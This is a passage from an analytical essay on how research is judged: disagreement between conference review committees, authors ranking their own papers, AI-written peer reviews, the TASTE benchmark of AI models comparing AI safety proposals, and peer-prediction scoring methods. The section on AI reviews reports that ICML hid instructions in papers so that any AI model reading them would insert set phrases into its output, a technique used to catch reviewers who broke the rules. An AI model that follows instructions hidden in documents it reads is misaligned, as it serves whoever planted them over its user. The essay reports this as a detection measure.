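The authors were much worse at predicting decisions. Their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, although the researchers had told them that recent conferences accepted about 21% of submissions. People may be able to compare their own papers sensibly even if they overrate all of them.

### Carelessness or real disagreement

Inconsistent decisions could mean that reviewers read carelessly, or that careful reviewers value different things. For example, one may care most about rigour and another about originality. Better reading would reduce the inconsistency caused by carelessness, but differences in values would persist even if every reviewer understood every paper perfectly.

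There is good evidence that some reviewers read carelessly. In 2021, one committee sometimes found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at another machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted. In 2014, the reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and gave higher scores with less confidence.

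Overwork is a less convincing explanation for the inconsistency as a whole. Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and the organisers had to recruit reviewers much more widely, yet the committees were no less consistent. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used a statistical model to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), from 2017 to 2025. The estimates were between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The model somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, so the lack of a trend is more informative than the exact level. However, reviewers may have been just as careless in 2014.

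Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior members of the 2021 committees to read the other committee's reviews and discussion of papers on which the two had split. They got feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, respondents said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision. They thought the other committee was right in only 7%. If missed errors had caused most of the splits, more respondents should have changed their minds when they saw the other reviews. But people are slow to admit mistakes, and those who replied may have been the most diligent.

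Borderline papers fit neither explanation well. A conference has to accept or reject each paper, so a slight difference in enthusiasm can reverse the decision. Area chairs had marked some recommendations as ones that could easily move up or down. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting these cases as disagreements, the rate of opposite decisions fell from 23.0% to 16.0%.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure the subjective part of the scores directly. Their model divides each score into three components:

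score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's particular opinion of this paper

The first component had a variance of 1.28 and the third 1.27. They conclude that, once leniency is removed, about half the variation in scores is subjective. However, the third component includes everything one reviewer thinks that the others don't. A reviewer who overlooks a broken proof adds to it just as much as one who finds the topic dull.

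Half may also be too low an estimate of the variation that reviewers don't share. If reviewers shared half the variation in their individual scores, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the averages of two committees of three would have a correlation of about 0.75. The measured correlation was 0.55, which implies a shared part of only about 29%. The gap may exist because reviewers on the same committee influence one another. Huang notes that scores converge during discussion, so a statistical model can wrongly attribute agreement within a committee to the quality of the paper.

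On balance, both explanations are partly right, but nobody has measured how much each one explains. Cortes and Lawrence recommend asking reviewers for separate scores on clarity, rigour, significance and originality, so that chairs can decide openly how much each should count. This would help distinguish disagreements about a paper from disagreements about priorities. They also warn against trying to remove all subjectivity. It may be better for reviewers' mistakes to vary, because a perfectly consistent process could reject the same kind of good paper every time.

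### Correcting scores with the authors' rankings

Another approach is to use what authors know about their own work. They have an obvious motive to overstate its merits, but an author who has submitted several papers can't claim that each is better than the others. Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, proposes the isotonic mechanism, which asks such authors to rank their submissions and then adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit the ranking while changing them as little as possible. If the reviewers' scores are y₁, y₂, … and the adjusted scores are r₁, r₂, …, the mechanism minimises

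(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + …

subject to the rule that no paper may score higher than one that the author ranks above it.

Suppose an author's four papers, A to D, get average scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks C above B. The mechanism replaces the scores of B and C with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. If the author had ranked the papers in the same order as the reviewers, the scores would not have changed.

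Su proves that authors do best by ranking honestly if three conditions hold:

- The author knows the true order of the papers.
- The reviewers' errors follow the same pattern whichever paper they fall on.
- The author's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each paper, and each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the one before.

The third condition matters because the mechanism can average scores but never changes their total. A false ranking tends to conflict with the reviewers' scores more often, so it causes more averaging and pushes the scores closer together. If B really is better than C, ranking C above B turns their scores of 7 and 4 into two scores of 5.5. C gains the 1.5 points that B loses, but points near the top are worth at least as much as points lower down, so the author gains nothing by lying. Su argues that the condition is realistic because very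 high scores can earn a paper a talk, which brings far more attention than acceptance alone.

But many authors mainly want to get papers accepted. If the conference accepts everything that scores at least 5, the honest ranking in this example gets A and B accepted, while the false one gets A, B and C accepted. Several commentators raised this objection, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge it in *Rejoinder*. They also accept that a professor might favour papers by students who are about to look for jobs. The first condition is doubtful as well. Rastogi and colleagues object that co-authors who disagree about a third of the time cannot all know the true order. Su answers such worries by arguing that an unsure author still does best by giving their most accurate ranking.

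The first large trial took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, collected rankings of 2,592 submissions from 1,342 authors, who knew the rankings would not affect decisions. To test the mechanism, the researchers picked one reviewer's score for each paper at random, adjusted it using the rankings and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. The mechanism reduced the average squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how the researchers combined co-authors' rankings.

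This result is useful, but the "ground truth" in the test is the average score that a very large number of reviewers would give. The test therefore shows that the mechanism predicted reviewers' opinions better, but not that those opinions were right. Some of the improvement probably came from averaging alone. A single reviewer's score is so noisy that pulling an author's scores closer together would tend to reduce the error even if the ranking were random. The rankings were only weakly related to the scores. Before authors replied to reviews, their top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 and their bottom-ranked papers averaged 4.50.

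Citations offer a check that does not depend on reviewers' scores. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) counted citations of the ICML 2023 papers over 16 months. The papers that authors ranked highest among their own received twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest, and the researchers conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do.

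| Average citations | Higher by author's ranking | Lower by author's ranking | Higher by final review score | Lower by final review score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

For accepted papers, the authors' advantage depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors had ranked first and the reviewers had scored below the authors' other work. The comparison covers 280 authors, so moving this paper from one group to the other changes the gap by about 7 citations, which is more than the difference between the two methods. The evidence from rejected papers is better, because the authors' rankings separated them clearly and the review scores barely did. Authors may also have promoted their favourite papers more, which would have made their rankings partly self-fulfilling.

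After further trials in 2024 and 2025, ICML began using the rankings in its review process in 2026. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference flags papers whose adjusted scores differ greatly from their original ones. Area chairs can then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer, but they do not learn whether the authors thought more or less highly of the paper than the reviewers did. A dishonest ranking can do less damage under this policy because it draws attention to a paper without raising its score. Participation is optional, and authors with only one submission have nothing to rank. However, 77% of the papers in 2023 had at least one author with several submissions.

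### AI-written reviews and AI reviewers

Reviewers now often use AI models, but it is difficult to tell how much. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference. Pangram, which makes software that detects AI-written text, classified 21% of them as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). These figures may be too high, because detectors often mistake human-written reviews polished by AI for AI-written ones.

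ICML 2026 tested two policies on reviewers' use of AI. One banned it, and the other let reviewers use AI models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues report that the conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively.

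In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an AI model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers to make an AI model insert two particular phrases into its output. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) says that the conference caught 506 reviewers this way. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the ban.

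Despite the cheating, the policies produced very different behaviour, since 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that allowing limited AI help has little effect on scores, but weaker evidence about reviews that AI writes in full, which both policies prohibited. An earlier study by Russo Latona and colleagues (2025), cited in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), found that AI-assisted reviews raised scores and acceptance rates, but it did not assign reviewers at random.

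Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better. Length explained about half of this difference. Kim and colleagues cite a 2022 NeurIPS experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence went further and commissioned its own AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers, in less than a day and for under $1 per paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and people still wrote reviews and made the decisions. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67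 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and overemphasized minor problems. Among reviewers and chairs, 49% said the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

The survey measures people's impressions, since they chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on published papers after adding flaws to them, and it found many more of the flaws than an AI model simply asked for a review. Planted flaws make it possible to check how well a reviewer finds mistakes. They are less help in judging whether a sound paper is important, where the human committees were least consistent.

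Using one AI system for every paper could make decisions much more consistent, because copies of the same model would probably agree more often than two human committees do. But the copies would also share blind spots, so they could reject the same kind of good paper every time, as Cortes and Lawrence feared. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers in one survey did not support official AI-generated reviews.

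## Research proposals compared by researchers and by AI models

Conference referees judge finished papers, but a funder or supervisor has to choose between projects before anyone has run an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can make that choice. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so researchers' opinions are the only standard, and much of the paper examines whether those opinions are consistent enough to use.

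### Building the test

Baig and colleagues started from 93 human-written proposals for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection cut these to three. This produced 135 proposals of about 250 words each, on 45 questions. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, which the researchers think raised the proposals' quality but made them less original. It may also have left the three proposals on each question close in merit.

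Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Each researcher, working alone, gave every proposal for that question an overall score from 1 (a typical AI idea) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher) and rated their confidence on the question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each revised their own scores.

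The two pairs never talked to each other, so one pair's scores can serve as a check on the other pair. Baig and colleagues call the people who provide the check "held-out researchers."

### Agreement before and after discussion

Before discussion, held-out researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, so chance-corrected agreement was 0.06, far below the 0.34 for the 2021 NeurIPS committees. Those committees pooled several reviewers and judged full papers, which probably also varied more in quality than the proposals.

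The paper's central result is that agreement reached 68% (0.36 after correcting for chance) for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. But discussion did not bring researchers closer together in general.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

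Talking may have helped researchers mainly by showing them which of their opinions to trust, because their confidence beforehand barely predicted agreement. The evidence for this is weak. The 59% comes from 70 comparisons and the 68% from 58, so the standard error of the difference is about 8.5 points, nearly as large as the difference. One researcher also supplied 30 of the 58, and that person's agreement with others was only slightly higher (62%) than across all their solo preferences (59%).

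### What the filters discard

Baig and colleagues wanted pairs in which one proposal was clearly better, so they also required the researcher's scores to differ by at least two points. They allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten pairs. To get enough pairs, they also paired proposals written for different questions, which was possible because everyone used the same scale. Often no held-out researcher had scored both proposals in such a pair, so they used one person's score for the first proposal and another person's for the second.

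| Filters so far | Preferences, same question | Agreement | Preferences, different questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong confidence after discussion | 65 | 68% | 914 | 64% |
| Scores at least two points apart | 19 | 83% | 147 | 79% |
| No proposal in more than ten pairs | 18 | 82% | 74 | 76% |

Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement by 15 points and discarded 83% of the confident preferences. The last filter removed 74 of the remaining 166 pairs. Before that, four proposals had dominated the set. One appeared in 40 pairs, so a judge could have got dozens of pairs wrong by misjudging it. The finished test has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

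Overall agreement on these pairs is 77%, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of human performance. The figure is rough, partly because the choice of which pairs to drop under the last filter was somewhat arbitrary. Dropping pairs at random gave 70% to 82%. Baig and colleagues also report 83% agreement when counting only held-out researchers who had scored both proposals, but this covers just 50 of the pairs. Leaving out the four dominant proposals gives about 70%. The labels also depend heavily on two of the ten researchers, who supplied 65 of the 92.

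The filters' main drawback is that a test built from clear cases provides little evidence about unclear ones. Of all the researchers' scores, 72% were 2 or 3, so someone choosing between proposals like these will usually face two that are no more than a point apart. TASTE has to leave out those choices because researchers agree on them too rarely for anyone's preference to serve as a label. The proposals in a close pair may still differ greatly in value, if one would lead to a discovery that nobody can foresee from 250 words.

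### Why the researchers disagreed

The NeurIPS experiments did not show how much inconsistency comes from careless reading and how much from real differences of opinion. Baig and colleagues recorded the paired discussions, so a rough answer is possible for proposals. Claude Fable 5 summarised the transcripts and assigned each of 129 disagreements to one main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
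| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Careful reading, clearer writing and a literature search might have prevented the 32% of disagreements that came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. Disagreements about facts are harder to remove, but experiments could eventually settle many of them. They can't settle how to weigh novelty against tractability. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while her partner objected that it was "just executing the prompt" and preferred something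 more original. They understood each other and kept their rankings, though she gave the two proposals equal scores in the end.

### Discussion and conformity

Methods for collecting expert opinion have long been designed to let experts learn from one another without simply deferring to one another. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to sway the rest. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows open discussion, but each expert makes one private estimate before the discussion and another afterward, and a coordinator averages the second estimates. TASTE's procedure resembles IDEA, but with groups of two and no averaging.

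The less assertive partner in a discussion may simply back down. TASTE protects against this better than LMCA, whose raters all discussed their scores together, because TASTE measures agreement between people who were in different conversations. Politeness within each pair would not make both pairs prefer the same proposal. But the pairs could still converge on whatever is conventional in the field if both conversations raise the same familiar objections.

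Averaging takes less effort than discussion, and it worked well for intelligence reports. Baig and colleagues therefore took strong-confidence scores from before the discussion and averaged each with the partner's score. Agreement with held-out researchers was 57% for the averages, 59% for the unaveraged scores, and 68% for strong-confidence preferences after discussion. They conclude that discussion adds something that the individual scores lack. This is plausible, since a partner who points out a misreading supplies information that an average doesn't contain. But the test puts averaging at a disadvantage, because it mixed confident scores with partners' scores that may have been guesses, while the 68% includes only people who were still confident after hearing the other side. The test also used only 44 comparisons.

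### AI models near chance

Baig and colleagues gave 19 AI models the researchers' rubric and asked them to predict the preference of the researcher who labelled each pair. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the rest scored between 41% and 59%. These scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. A model that guessed at random on all 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best of 19 such models would be expected to score about 60%.

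Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 has real skill. It scored 69% on pairs from different questions when it could see the questions, and its overall score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. How far it trails people is also uncertain. On the 52 pairs without the four dominant proposals, it scored 62%, compared with about 70% for the held-out researchers.

Some models gave unstable judgments. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed the most sensitive model's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average, although asking again in the same order also changed it by 16. Reversing the order changed Fable 5's probability by only 4 points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the final scores average over both orders.

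The models also paid too much attention to the question that had prompted the proposals. The rubric told judges to disregard how well a proposal answered the question, but 42% of the models' justifications on pairs from the same question still relied mainly on this, compared with 5% on pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points, from about 29% to 47%, which is still only about chance. They may have done worse than chance when they saw the question because a proposal that follows it closely can strike a researcher as unoriginal.

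The models also had different priorities from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models mostly chose the proposal they considered more important, and their judgements of importance correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences. So the models could recognise something the researchers valued but gave it little weight. Whether that is poor judgement depends on how much novelty should count, and the researchers disagreed about that.

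A higher score does not necessarily mean better judgement. Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66% when it was also given examples of the researchers' earlier ratings and comments, but models given such examples often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. Baig and colleagues therefore left the examples out of the main test.

Newer models were not reliably better than older ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from July 2026, scored 51% and 48%, although Baig and colleagues place them among the most capable models on general tests of AI agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight model from October 2025, scored 56%. Either the models lacked the researchers' judgement, or the labels partly reflect personal tastes that greater general ability would not help a model predict.

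### Whether anyone had enough time

Both the researchers and the models might have done better under other conditions. Researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals alone and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. The models answered a single prompt without any discussion. The 77% is for researchers who had talked to a partner, so it does not show that a researcher working alone would beat Fable 5.

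More time would probably have helped the researchers somewhat, since misreading and ignorance of earlier work caused about a quarter of their disagreements. It would have helped less with differences in expectations and priorities, which caused 44%. Among the models, only Fable 5 clearly benefited from longer reasoning, both when it compared proposals and when it scored them one at a time.

Baig and colleagues give two reasons to distrust quick judgements. In a separate comparison without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred AI-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. The researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so they might have missed a difference in quality. Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round in December 2025, without telling the people choosing. One came 37th out of 74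 and the other last. Nobody noticed that an AI model had written them, which Baig and colleagues attribute partly to the models' ability and partly to hurried review.

### Labels from citations and reviewers

Other tests use existing records instead of asking researchers to compare proposals. For *TastyBench* (2025), Parv Mahajan and two colleagues took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and ranked them by how quickly the papers gained citations over 15 months. AI models then read a summary of each paper's main idea and compared the papers in pairs, which gave a second ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the citation ranking. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read the full introductions and methods, but those sections often discuss the papers' results.

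Citation labels are easy to collect and come from many people, but they have the same weaknesses that Cortes and Lawrence found when they used citations to check reviewers. The test also had no human participants. If experts could not predict citation speed from a summary either, the models' failure would be weak evidence about their judgement.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, used conference reviews to label research plans as sound or unsound. They asked whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis, a narrower question than whether a project is worth doing. They selected 1,099 of 35,209 ICLR submissions, all with reviewers who broadly agreed about soundness, and used an AI model to extract the research plan without the results. They labelled plans with an average soundness score of 3 or more as sound and those with 2 or less as unsound. Like TASTE,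 the test leaves out the cases in between.

With an ordinary prompt, twelve AI models approved 74.0% of the unsound plans on average. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the unsound plans, but they also recognised far fewer of the sound ones.

| Average of twelve models | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound plans rejected | 26.0% | 80.1% |
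| Sound plans approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Average of the two | 58.9% | 58.2% |

The strict prompt made the models harsher without making them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because a judge that would approve or reject everything still has to choose one proposal. However, it cannot show whether either proposal deserves to go ahead.

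Some of these errors may come from the reviewers' labels, because the reviewers had read complete papers and may have marked them down for flaws that were invisible in the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had twelve machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans, one researcher to each, without seeing the results. The models approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound, almost the same as the 65.3% they approved when the reviewers' labels determined which of the 327 were unsound. An AI system that could consult the literature was also too lenient, which suggests that lack of information is only part of the problem. But GPT-5.4 could spot glaring flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

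In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI models read the literature up to 2025 and write research proposals, then compared these with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. Using later papers as the standard penalises good ideas that a community overlooked.

AI models do much better when they can learn from experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and let them design experiments, see the results and try again, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because the problems were set in advance, the test did not measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.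 *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar division in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

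## Forecasts and opinions scored against other people's answers

Forecasting tournaments can pay people for accuracy once the outcome is known. That would not have worked for the researchers who compared proposals for TASTE, because no outcome will ever show who was right. In such cases, an organiser can use peer prediction, which scores each person's answer against other people's answers. These methods are meant to reward honest, careful answers more than lazy or insincere ones.

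### Why paying for agreement fails

A simple scheme pays two people when their answers match, but this can reward them for hiding disagreement and giving the expected answer. Suppose a philosopher believes that the case of Chuck refutes utilitarianism, but expects 80% of the panel to say that it doesn't. If the organiser matches her with a random colleague on the panel, she can expect to win the prize 20% of the time by answering honestly and 80% of the time by lying.

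Paying people to match each other's answers also gives them a reason not to think. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They all win a large prize if their answers match. Each answer is an equilibrium, meaning that if all three people give it, nobody can gain by switching alone. Since the prize is the same whichever answer they agree on, they may as well all say 0 and skip the work.

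An organiser who knows how people's opinions are related can do better. Suppose a new kettle is equally likely to be a good model or a bad one. A good model works for 80% of buyers and a bad one for 30%. If Ann's kettle works, she should think there is a 66% chance that Bob's works too. If hers fails, she should put that chance at 41%. The organiser asks Ann only whether her kettle works, turns her report into the matching forecast about Bob, and pays her according to how well that forecast predicts Bob's report. As long as Bob reports honestly, Ann can expect to earn the most by being honest too, because her payment then depends on the forecast she believes.

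The drawback is that the organiser needs to know the 80%, the 30% and the even odds in advance, and nobody has such figures for opinions about Chuck.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method that gets the missing figures from the respondents themselves. In his Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted score well. A person who chooses answer k scores

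ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who chose answer j, yⱼ is this person's prediction of that share, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions (for two predictions, the square root of their product). The first term is the information score, which depends on the person's answer. The second is the prediction score, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The organiser chooses the positive number α to set how much the prediction score counts.

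Suppose that everyone predicts 20% yes and 80% no, and that 30% then say yes. The information scores are

- yes: ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41
- no: ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13

Everyone's prediction score is 0.3 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.7) = −0.03. If α is 1, the minority who said yes each get a total score of 0.38 and those who said no each get −0.16, because more people said yes than anyone expected.

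Honesty pays because a person's own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that either 30% or 10% of people hold the view "yes", and that the two are equally likely. Someone who holds it has a reason to favour the first possibility, just as someone who draws a red card has a reason to think the deck has many. By Bayes' theorem, she now thinks the 30% case has a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, and so she expects 25% of people to say yes. Someone who holds the opposite view expects about 19%. She can therefore count on others to underestimate how common her opinion is, and so can he for his. If everyone else is honest, the expected information scores are:

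| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Believes yes | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Believes no | −0.20 | 0.01 |

Each person does best by telling the truth, even one who knows that her view is probably in the minority. She would have had a reason to lie if the scheme had rewarded matching other people's answers.

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium under these assumptions:

- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and updates them by Bayes' theorem. The organiser doesn't need to know what those beliefs are.
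- People who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusion about everyone else, and people with different opinions draw different ones.
- There are enough respondents that one person's answer hardly changes the averages.
- Respondents want the highest expected score, and expect the others to be honest.

The first two assumptions are hard to meet. A philosopher who has read surveys of her profession may already know that most of her colleagues disagree with her, so her own opinion tells her nothing new about theirs. If everyone has read the same survey, they all predict the true share of each answer, so every information score is ln(1) = 0 and the serum gives nobody a reason to be honest.

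Other equilibria remain. If all respondents choose yes or no by tossing a coin and predict an even split, every information score is again 0 and nobody can gain by answering sincerely. Prelec showed that no equilibrium has a higher expected information score than honesty. This gives respondents some reason to settle on honesty, but they could get the same score by all saying the opposite of what they think.

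Researchers have mostly tested the serum on what people know about themselves. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) mainly asked people whether they recognised particular items. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others that found more honest answers in online surveys when the serum was used. An honest answer in such surveys is usually correct, because people know whether they recognise a brand, but an honest opinion about Chuck may still be wrong.

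### Answers that are surprisingly popular

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use the same two questions to choose an answer for the whole group. They pick whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. A minority knows that the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and those who say no expect to be outnumbered, so the average prediction for yes is very high and the actual vote falls short of it. The surprisingly popular answer is therefore no, which is correct. When the same people consider whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, yes gets more votes than predicted, so the rule keeps the majority's correct answer.

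Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the people who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right. Prelec and colleagues prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always succeed, even if every voter reasons perfectly. Their proof uses idealised versions of the two questions:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
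| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, although the correct answers differ. Only the predictions tell the two questions apart.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with known answers. Respondents judged statements about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of paintings. The rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where respondents were also asked about their confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a vote weighted by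 confidence.

The art prices show how a majority can do worse than its members. Professionals know that works worth more than $30,000 are rare, so each sensibly leans towards a low price for an unfamiliar painting. But the vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter, and it outweighs what each has noticed about the painting. An average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

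Something similar could happen when a panel judges an argument. If most philosophers start from the same textbook reply to an objection, a vote will count that reply many times, and the few who have found a flaw in it will be outvoted. They would probably expect this, as the people who knew about Harrisburg did.

Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. Respondents predicted a fairly even split on most of the general-knowledge questions, so the rule had few chances to overturn a majority. People may find it just as hard to predict opinion on an unfamiliar philosophical question.

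The rule also fails when the evidence available to all respondents is misleading, because it can only recover knowledge that some of them already have. The rule could not have corrected the physicists of 1880 about the ether, because none of them yet had the evidence against it. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence". When nearly everyone agrees, the rule can even favour a fringe belief. If 3% of respondents say that the Earth is flat, but respondents predict on average that only 1% will, "flat" is the surprisingly popular answer.

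A deeper difficulty is that the argument for the rule may not apply to conceptual questions. The argument compares two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't, and assumes that more people would say yes in the first. This is reasonable because the location of the capital affects what people learn at school. It is disputed whether the truth about utilitarianism has a similar effect on what philosophers believe. Many philosophers also think that basic moral truths could not have been different, and if so, it is unclear what the second world would be. Prelec and colleagues say that the rule can handle disputes about law, history and artistic merit, but they tested it only on questions whose answers they could look up.

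### Forecasters who predict each other

Karger and colleagues wanted forecasts about events too distant to score and about policies that a government might never adopt. Their method, reciprocal scoring, uses forecasters with good track records. The organiser divides them into two groups that cannot communicate and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

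This looks like rewarding agreement, and on its own it would have the same lazy equilibria. Karger and colleagues rely on the participants' reputations to rule those out. Suppose Anna always does serious modelling, Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the tournament does, and all three expect anyone who works hard to reach the same answer. Then Bob and Charlie can win the prize only by working hard too.

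They discuss several ways the method might still go wrong. Forecasters may think the other group is biased and copy the bias, friends in different groups may collude, and people may be lazy. Someone with private information may also ignore it, assuming the other group hasn't seen it. For this last problem, they recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

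A simple model shows what the method requires. Each forecaster wants to keep the following total as low as possible:

a(f − θ)² + b(f − m)² + cost of effort

In this expression f is the forecast, θ is the truth and m is the average of everyone's forecasts. The number a reflects how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and b reflects the size of the prize. The model assumes that each person's information is centred on the truth, with independent errors. A forecaster's best guess about θ is then also their best guess about m, so they do best by reporting it. Raising the prize gets them to work harder, which makes the average more accurate.

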